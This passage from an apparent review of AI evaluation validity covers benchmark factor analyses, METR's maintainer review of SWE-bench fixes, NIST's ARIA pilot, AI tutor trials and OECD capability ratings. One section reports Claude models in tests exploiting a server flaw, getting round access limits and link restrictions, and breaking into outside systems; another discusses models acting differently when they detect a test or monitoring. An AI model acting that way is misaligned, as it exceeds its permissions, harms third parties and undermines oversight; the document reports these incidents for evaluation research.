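where c is the score expected from guessing, β represents the difficulty of the task, and α represents how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a yes-or-no task, c is 0.5. With β at 0 and α at 1, a score of 75% becomes 0 and 79% becomes 0.3, while 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9. Four percentage points near the top therefore count about five times as much as four points in the middle.

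He fitted four versions to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects and recognising sarcasm. The RMSEA values in the table measure how badly each version fits, so lower is better. The last column gives the largest factors' shares of the variation the tasks have in common.

| Scores | Does the version include size? | RMSEA | Shares of the largest factors |
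|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not given |
| Converted | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was largely a stand-in for size, and that it disappears once the model includes size explicitly. The third row casts doubt on this, because the dominant factor had already split up when Kearns converted the scores, before he added size. The floor and ceiling in the raw scores are therefore a more likely explanation for the change. Adding size made the RMSEA slightly worse but improved AIC and BIC, which weigh a model's fit against its complexity.

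The three main factors in the full version are plausible. The first loads on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require a model to track changes over several steps. But Kearns named these themes only after seeing the results, and all three factors still correlated with model size.

He also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, he used the lowest 80% of scores to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for the leading alternative and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between his model and the leading alternative was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounted for about 70% of it. Both clearly did better than size alone, but the evidence that his model beats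 the alternative is weak.

### What if better models are better at everything?

All this work on correlations faces the same objection. Capable models tend to be good at most things, so nearly all scores will rise together in a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but the correlation would mostly vanish in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, knowledge and reasoning might be separate abilities in AI systems even though Desai and colleagues couldn't tell them apart.

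Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for general ability. They suggest that later studies first remove the single combination of scores that best explains the differences between models, and then see whether tests of the same concept still agree. To check whether their findings depended on older models, they repeated the analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and on 26 released later. Eight of the nine main results held in both halves, and the ninth was in the same direction but less certain. This suggests that the findings don't depend on the models' age, but it doesn't rule out an effect of general ability, because each half still contained both small and large models.

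When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but far from all of it. The rest could still reflect general ability, because models of the same size can differ greatly in their training data and methods.

The choice of models also affects which factors appear. Kearns describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors among 29 models, and a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found one dominant factor among 591. The studies also used different tests, which may explain part of the difference. Kearns adds that language models are hardly a stable population like the one psychologists study, because companies may release only their successful models and new models quickly replace old ones.

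Near-duplicate models are another difficulty. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them as redundant, whereas Kearns kept almost every model on the leaderboard. If many entries are slight variations on a few originals, 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Desai and colleagues dealt with this by treating each model family as one unit when they calculated uncertainty.

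The general-scales method avoids the problem of choosing a population of models. Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers and the demands of the items, so adding or removing other models does not change the estimates. The estimates do depend on the rubrics and on how GPT-4o applies them. The two approaches can go wrong for different reasons, so they are more convincing together. A claim that a benchmark measures reasoning has decent support if most of its items are rated as demanding a lot of logical reasoning and its scores correlate more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on knowledge tests.

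An experiment would be better still. Researchers could train one copy of a model further on mathematics and another on law, then see which benchmark scores rise. If the first copy improved on every mathematics benchmark and the second on none, general ability would be an unlikely explanation. Kearns proposes a different intervention, altering the parts of a model's network that seem to be linked to an ability.

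### The case for publishing every answer

Outsiders can judge little about a benchmark's coverage and specificity from total scores alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the model's response, its score and the test conditions. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

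One of its examples is a part of bAbI that is meant to test simple deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped items that the same models tended to get wrong, and the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, a pattern that a total score would not show. The deduction is the same whichever animal is correct, so items that tested only deduction shouldn't divide this way. Some models may have favoured certain animals, for example by choosing "wolf" because people commonly fear wolves.

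The researchers also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They found four factors, which they interpreted as multi-step quantitative work, recall, explaining concepts and applied judgement. Items from the same subject, such as physics, could load on different factors. Scores on the quantitative items correlated with scores on GPQA and on a benchmark of Olympiad mathematics, while scores on the recall items correlated less with both. GPT-5 generated names for the factors from 100 items each, and the researchers then revised them, so the names are tentative.

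This result seems to conflict with the finding by Desai and colleagues that knowledge and reasoning tests are indistinguishable. A likely explanation is that most benchmarks contain both kinds of item, and total scores combine them. The demand profiles support this explanation, since many benchmarks had demands that their designers had not mentioned. If it is correct, researchers might separate the two abilities more easily by sorting items than by comparing whole benchmarks.

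Item-level data can also reveal faulty questions, usually by correlating success on one item with the score on all the others. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of poor items than MMLU, as its designers intended, but expert review had missed some. To check whether these results depended on the choice of models, the researchers resampled 122 models and also left out one developer's models at a time. The item statistics for MMLU-Pro stayed fairly stable, but this doesn't show that its four factors would also be stable.

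Publishing test items risks data contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and that evaluators can delay publication or give access only to verified researchers. Filtering works only if developers want to do it, so delays and restricted access seem more dependable. An institute with a hidden test set, such as NIST, could also publish whether each model got each numbered question right without publishing the questions. Outsiders could then spot items with strange results, but they would have to ask the institute to explain them.

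Resources are a smaller obstacle, because evaluators already have the responses and mostly need to convert and check them. Collecting such data from scratch takes more. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips for their 53 models. Because they have published the results, the maker of a new bias benchmark could run it on some of the same models and find out, with fairly little computing, whether its scores follow those of other bias tests or those of reasoning tests.

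## What tests in real settings add

Even a complete record of a model's answers to benchmark questions doesn't show what happens when people rely on the model at work or school. Finding that out requires testing the model in real use or in a realistic simulation of it.

Realism improves validity when it adds something the benchmark left out that affects results in use. The medical-advice trial added patients, who didn't know which symptoms to mention. In programming, the missing part can be the colleague who reads the code.

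### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. The tasks are realistic, but the grading differs from that in a real project, where a maintainer reads each change before merging it into the main version.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change.

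METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their judgement was strict, inconsistent or both. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

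The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's calculations leave out. If we work back from the averages, this error alone could put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but the standard error understates the uncertainty about its size.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Whether a rejection counts against the benchmark depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a model can fix bugs, a fix that doesn't work matters, but poor style hardly does. Both matter to the claim that a model can replace a programmer.

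METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, without the comments and chance to revise that a programmer usually gets, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The review also differed from normal practice, because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks and METR asked them to ignore the rule that a change should come with its own tests. The newest model dates from 2025, so the study doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept the work of current models.

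Automated graders can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 31 changes that the grader had failed and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues, so in this sample the grader erred mostly by being too lenient.

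A benchmark can also mislead readers about how much a model helps its users. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. The best models at the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. METR thinks the gap between graders' and maintainers' judgments makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

METR kept the benchmark's tasks and changed the judge. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) also changes who talks to the system. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, testers check an application's claimed abilities, which they did in the pilot by sending it a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes, under what NIST calls "pseudo-real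 world conditions".

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three scenarios, which involved discussing a series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), respecting a user's diet (Meal Planner) and planning a trip (Pathfinder).

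The scenarios stand in for more serious risks. In the instructions to red teamers, NIST (2025) compares spoilers to private or dangerous information, unsuitable recipes to harmful bias, and invented landmarks to false statements in general. This lets ordinary people take part safely, but evaluators need separate evidence that the results carry over to the serious risks. A model that reveals television spoilers might still protect medical records, if its developer trained it carefully to do so and never considered spoilers.

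Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. In one set of judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they answered "yes" 49 times (18%) and "no" 218 times. These figures include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause violations, so they are not rates for ordinary use. The 111 undecided judgements also show that realistic tests can be harder to grade. A program can always check whether an arithmetic answer matches the answer key, but a person may be unable to decide whether a hint counts as a spoiler.

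NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. *Branching Out* (2025) explains the method, called a measurement tree, which summarises individual answers step by step. NIST published three examples:

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
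| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task. Comparisons within a row are more informative, though only red teaming and field testing include questionnaires. Model testing made application A look better than it did in the field, and C look worse. The prompts help explain C's result. All eight were about food for the Fourth of July, and they included a request that few people planning dinner would make, for hamburgers and hot dogs that were as raw as possible.

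Application B did worst in field testing. Users gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers, but only middling scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application can avoid revealing spoilers by telling people very little, and ordinary users are more likely to notice this than red teamers who are looking for spoilers.

In these examples, the overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores. This rule is cautious because good results at one level can't offset bad results at another. But it also means that eight prompts about a barbecue determined application C's overall score.

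ARIA's use of "validity" could confuse readers of its results. In the pilot, NIST defined validity as how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use, so the term describes the application, not the test. NIST chose which questions counted towards this measure only after testing had finished. In future, it plans to choose them at the design stage, report uncertainty and consider giving some answers more weight. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

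Even the field tests rate no higher than REALISTIC under the OECD-commissioned rubric's definitions, because the instructions began with "Suppose you want to" and participants did not have to eat the meals.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers have tested AI tutors in real schools and universities, with students whose results mattered to them. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results:

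| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classes | Middle-school students in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | Course assistant based on GPT-4o |
| Setting | Maths lessons that teachers led | Daily remedial maths sessions | Courses in many subjects |
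| Duration | Eight weeks | Two years | One semester |
| Outcome | Maths test | Maths achievement | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations (SD) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 |

An effect of +0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and an effect of −0.37 SD would move the same student to about the 36th.

#### Sierra Leone: teachers in charge

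Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the first trial. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with the tutor, and the class then discussed it. An outside organisation wrote and administered the tests.

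The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The study included many students, but the researchers randomised only 48 classes, which limits the result's precision.

Stronger students also gained more, with each extra SD of initial maths ability adding about 0.2 SD to the benefit. If that pattern holds across the range, a student one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges this difference and says that tools should help weaker students most.

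#### Tennessee: a tutor that students seldom used

Khanmigo, like Gemini, was set up to coach students instead of giving them answers. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), 96% of students tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. When the median student made a mistake in an exercise session, they asked it for help only 17% of the time. Many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

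The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Khanmigo's explanations could have scored very well on a tutoring benchmark without the score predicting this result, because most of the explanations never reached anyone. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours the researchers requested, probably largely because their teachers had built it into lessons.

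#### Maryland: lower grades

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to offer an AI assistant or to teach without it. Instructors chose which course materials it could use. The −0.37 SD figure comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was −0.29 SD, with weaker statistical evidence.

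Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions, fell by 0.90 SD. About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. The assistant may have replaced some of the work through which students learn. But if participation counted towards grades, grades could also have fallen without an equal loss of knowledge. An independent test, like the one in Sierra Leone, would have helped to separate lost knowledge from lost marks for participation.

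#### Why the results don't contradict each other

All three trials took place in real settings, but each covered a small part of what people mean by "AI tutoring". They differed in subject, age group, tutor, teaching method and outcome, so the results alone don't show which difference mattered most. Tennessee's small gains are close to what the Sierra Leone pattern would predict for weaker students, but the two groups of students are so different that the match is only suggestive.

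Under the rubric, each trial is REAL-LIFE and, for a claim about AI tutors in general, BIASED. The same trial can cover a narrower claim well. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost requested the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The trial in the university's own courses left out some instructors and subjects, but it was much better evidence for that decision than a trial in Sierra Leone.

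Tests in real settings still need a fair comparison. Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, a maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But students weren't randomly assigned to use it, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

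Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March, but advised against broad conclusions about American schools. Trials also go out of date quickly. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Google and Fab AI accepted this because an ordinary class would also have used the latest version. This approach suits a school choosing a service but makes the trial less useful for comparing models.

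### Realism against isolation

The researchers in the Sierra Leone trial obtained ethical approval and the consent of parents and teachers. When an AI agent visits websites during a test, the owners of those sites usually have not consented.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

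A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more serious effects. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, as it normally did in these tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

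The OECD-commissioned rubric doesn't cover a test's effects on the outside world. Its containedness facet covers only whether outside factors can affect the test's results. This gap mattered less for older campaigns such as the ROSE Challenge, where a robot could damage the crops in its own plot but couldn't send a form to a government agency.

For a known kind of mistake, an isolated test may well be better than one in a real setting. Testers can build a copy of a website whose forms don't send anything, then count how often a model submits a form that it shouldn't. They can repeat the test a hundred times without troubling anyone, and the page stays the same for the next model.

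But a simulated copy of the web contains only what its builders thought to include. Anthropic's list of unintended actions also includes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. That behaviour could not have shown up in a simulation without such a service. Real websites also have confusing layouts, outdated pages and login screens, and an agent that works well on tidy copies might fail on them.

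One compromise is to develop a test on copies of websites and then run it a few times on the live web, with a person approving each action that could affect someone else. This would keep much of the web's variety, but the approvals would slow the test and make it less like unsupervised use.

Testers also need to check that isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents.

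These incidents are hard to interpret as evidence of how Claude would behave in normal use. The actions were real, but the model had been told in its instructions that they weren't. A person who breaks into a building during what they believe is a security exercise might not do it otherwise. But the model may have had good reason to notice that the situation was real, so a sound interpretation has to consider what it could have worked out.

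### When a model recognises a test

A weeding robot works the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it, but language models can pick up clues in their instructions and surroundings, and sometimes behave differently when they appear to be under test or observation. The realism of a test therefore depends partly on the system taking it. A scenario may pass for ordinary work with one model and look like an obvious test to another, so a single facet value for the test can't describe both cases.

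This matters most in tests of what a model tends to do. Solving a hard mathematics problem shows that a model can solve it, whether or not it has recognised a benchmark. But a model that refuses to delete a company's records in a scenario that looks staged might still delete them in a real office.

UK AISI changes one feature of a situation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, testers can tell a model that people are monitoring it. If it then deletes important messages less often, its behaviour probably depends on whether people would notice. The institute varied 12 such features across 11 test environments, in more than 600,000 runs.

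Experiments like these can show which details a realistic test needs to get right. If the presence of a supervisor changes the results and the name of the company doesn't, testers should focus on making the supervisor realistic. The method is limited because a model that has already recognised the environment as artificial may not believe a statement about monitoring.

Testers can also rate a scenario's realism directly by mixing transcripts from the test with transcripts of ordinary use and asking a person or a model to pick out the tests. If the judge does no better than chance, the scenario is fairly convincing, at least to that judge. If the judge succeeds, its reasons can help the testers improve the scenario. For example, if the giveaway was that an invented company's first email contained proof of fraud, the testers can add more routine emails. The best judge is probably the model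 under test or a closely related model, since a detail that people overlook may still be a clue for the model.

Replaying real conversations spares testers much of the need to invent material. They take conversations they have permission to use, remove personal details, and cut each one off just before the old model's reply. The new model then writes the next reply, and a rater assesses it. The user's spelling mistakes, vague requests and changes of mind remain. For example, replaying the incomplete first messages from the medical-advice trial would preserve a difficulty that a neatly written exam question removes.

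Replay works best for one reply at a time. If the new model's reply is a question about how quickly a headache came on, the recorded user can't answer it, and the next recorded message may no longer make sense. Testers can use another model to generate the user's messages from then on, but the rest of the conversation is then a simulation. Replaying an agent's work also requires the files, websites and software as they were at the time. The sample can still be biased, because conversations with last year's model come from the people who used it, for the things they thought it could do.

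## How official bodies use judgements of test quality

Most well-known AI tests began as research tools. In 2022 and 2023, raters classified 36 tests by purpose and chose "research" for nearly all of them. Companies and governments now also use test results to decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Such a test would count as CONFORMITY if its makers wanted to certify that models meet some standard, but OTHER is probably the better value if agencies only treat the results as advice.

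### One test, two purposes

A test that works well for one purpose can fail for another. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mentions hiring software as an example. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are strong candidates. Program A selects 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones, and program B selects 60, including 57 of the strong ones. A has better recall, finding 95% of the strong candidates compared with 57% for B. But B has better precision, because 95% of the people it selects are strong, compared with 32% for A. A firm that worries about missing good people should prefer A, and a firm with little time for interviews should prefer B. A test that reports only recall would suit the first firm but could lead the second to choose the wrong program.

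Purpose also affects how much error people can tolerate. A margin of error of three percentage points hardly matters to a researcher comparing models that scored 60% and 80%, but it matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether a model that scored 81% meets a pass mark of 80%.

The right settings also depend on the purpose of the test. Testers should leave a model's safeguards on to find out what ordinary users could learn from it about chemical weapons, and switch them off to find out what someone who gets around the safeguards could learn. The network wants evaluators to record and justify this choice. It also suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

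### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD project that commissioned the rubric aimed to tell policymakers what AI can do, which is hard to work out from raw scores. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, and raises the question of whether this score means AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 describes AI that matches people in every aspect of the ability. Cohn, Hernández-Orallo, Messina and Ribeiro, who had developed or applied the facets, helped write scales. The indicators compare AI with people, so their value for the reference facet is RELATIVE, but the rubric's preferred value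 is ABSOLUTE.

To rate AI on a scale, experts look for the highest level at which it performs reliably. Ideally, AI systems and people would take comparable formal tests, but many areas have none, as the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains. The experts therefore also used competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the remaining gaps with their own judgement. They also assessed how relevant existing tests were. The facets were in large part meant for this, but the published ratings don't include facet values.

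The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024. The evidence for them, which the OECD describes scale by scale, varies a great deal:

| Scale | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Major benchmarks for about 20 kinds of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Few benchmarks, so analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests that could be adapted, and example systems |
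| Creativity | 3 | No comprehensive benchmark, so example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with each question rated for its demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | A sample of 120 applications and ratings of 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Eleven benchmark tasks, with no comprehensive benchmark for levels 4 and 5 |
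| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Few benchmarks, so research papers, workshops and interviews |

The vision rating is among the best supported. It draws on 120 applications chosen from a database of more than 600. Half of the 120 were rated at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. It also draws on ratings of 32 component skills, based on research papers, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. The application and skill ratings both suggested that level 3 is the highest level at which reliable systems exist.

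For metacognition, the authors estimated how much each question demanded, much as in the later work on general scales. To check specificity, they also used general benchmarks to compare metacognitive performance with ordinary difficulty. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory has weaker support because it is based on the systems' design, not their test results. A design can show that a system has no long-term memory, but not how well a system uses the memory it has.

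Benchmarks are most common for the middle levels of the scales. For the upper levels, experts gave estimates even where they had no solid measurements. Yet a government would probably want the firmest evidence for those levels, since a claim that AI had reached level 4 or 5 could affect decisions about schools and jobs.

The rule for assigning a level is also unclear. In one chapter, a system has to show most aspects of the ability described at a level, while in another, AI at that level can simulate all of them, although any single system may lack some. LLMs received level 3 for language even though the experts thought they reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn continuously. LLMs would probably have received level 2 under a strict reading of the second rule.

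Level 3 isn't equally difficult on all of the OECD's scales. Critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale, while critical thinking appears at level 5 on the language scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to make the scales more consistent.

#### After the first ratings

The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026 and to include reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1. Its later publications have mainly added to the method and its uses. Its November 2025 technical report explains how the experts built the scales and responds to reviewers' comments. It also adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the trial version had left out.

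*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares the nine scales with what different occupations require. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities a job needs. Gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that require complex decisions, responsibility and an understanding of other people. The OECD's ratings from November 2024 are a poor guide to the AI of late 2026, so exposure estimates based on them would be too low for some jobs.

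The OECD also invites researchers to submit benchmarks to an online repository, and experts judge whether the benchmarks are suitable evidence for future ratings. The OECD planned to identify the levels that most need new tests and to start developing some of those tests in 2027. This plan is close to one of the original hopes for the facets, which was that policymakers could use them to find gaps in testing.

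### What guidance asks of evaluators

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It wrote its voluntary guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models.

The network asks evaluators to state why they are testing, then define the construct precisely, say what they have left out, and measure its parts separately where possible. For instance, an evaluator testing the ability to answer graduate-level science questions would have to say which sciences count. These steps closely resemble the recommendations from the review of 445 benchmarks.

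Evaluators should next examine each candidate benchmark, including some of its questions, and record how it relates to their aim:

- If it measures the construct directly, they should check whether it covers the relevant tasks in a suitable format.
- If it is only related to the construct, they need evidence for the connection, such as expert knowledge or an analysis of how someone might misuse the model.
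- If it is meant to predict a real-world outcome, they should say so.

Test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical. If a model shows signs of recognising a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect validity.

The network warns that evaluators who adjust their prompts on the questions used for the final score will tend to overestimate the model. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. They should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

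The guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results. This is a large gap for anyone who agrees with Messick that validity concerns the meaning of a score.

In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for organisations that evaluate language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the three main parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST accepted comments on them until 31 March. The network's July guide builds on this draft.

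Both documents concentrate on automated tests. They leave out studies of uplift, which measure how much AI helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search. NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about these in November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

Official bodies can't yet recommend a standard procedure for establishing construct validity. NIST lists "How can evaluation designers and practitioners develop construct validity?" among questions about AI measurement.

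#### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that a result isn't caused by a flaw in the test, and external validity means that it also holds under real-world conditions.

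Signing the code is voluntary, so only signatories commit to these requirements. The EU's AI Act is binding, and following the code is one way for a company to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet its obligations under the Act by other means.

The code's three terms correspond only roughly to the rubric's. External validity depends on both coverage and realism. Poor specificity can undermine internal validity, for example when a model fails a chemistry test because it misunderstands the answer format. Reproducibility is one of the rubric's consistency facets, so a developer could meet the code's reproducibility requirement with a test that measures the wrong thing.

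### Evaluation Cards

Outsiders can check whether evaluators followed such guidance only if the evaluators publish enough about their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for recording this information and showing what is missing. Each card combines facts about a benchmark, a model and a test run. The benchmark fields include its goals, how it defines its construct, its scoring rules, its intended uses and its known limitations. The test run fields include who reported the score and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

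To decide what the cards should record, the researchers searched for papers that recommend ways to evaluate AI or report the results. They found 748 candidates and kept 52, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. The reviewers agreed closely when sorting the recommendations (Cohen's kappa was 0.87 to 0.90 on questions with a single answer). The researchers also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed to know.

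The framework covers an evaluation from design to publication. The cards include only information that is likely to appear in published sources, so decisions about pilot runs, for example, belong in separate records. Software fills in most of the fields from existing databases, partly using a language model.

A card also shows exactly which test a score comes from. For example, GPT-5 reportedly scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The card shows that this is the accuracy the company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. The score therefore doesn't cover the whole of MATH.

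The cards capture some of the six validity facets much better than others:

| Facet | What the network asks evaluators to do | Most relevant information on a card |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State why they are testing | Goals and intended uses |
| Capability | Define the construct | Definition of the construct |
| Reference | Add human or AI baselines where useful | Metric and range of possible scores |
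| Coverage | Check that items cover the relevant tasks | Subsets of the benchmark and known limitations |
| Specificity | Measure parts separately and look for formatting errors | Known limitations |
| Realism | Approximate real conditions | Intended uses, for readers to compare with the tasks |

The cards have particular fields for purpose and capability. They provide only background information on coverage, specificity and realism, so readers have to judge those three themselves.

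#### What was missing

The researchers applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and the maximum length of an answer for 95.6%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

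For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

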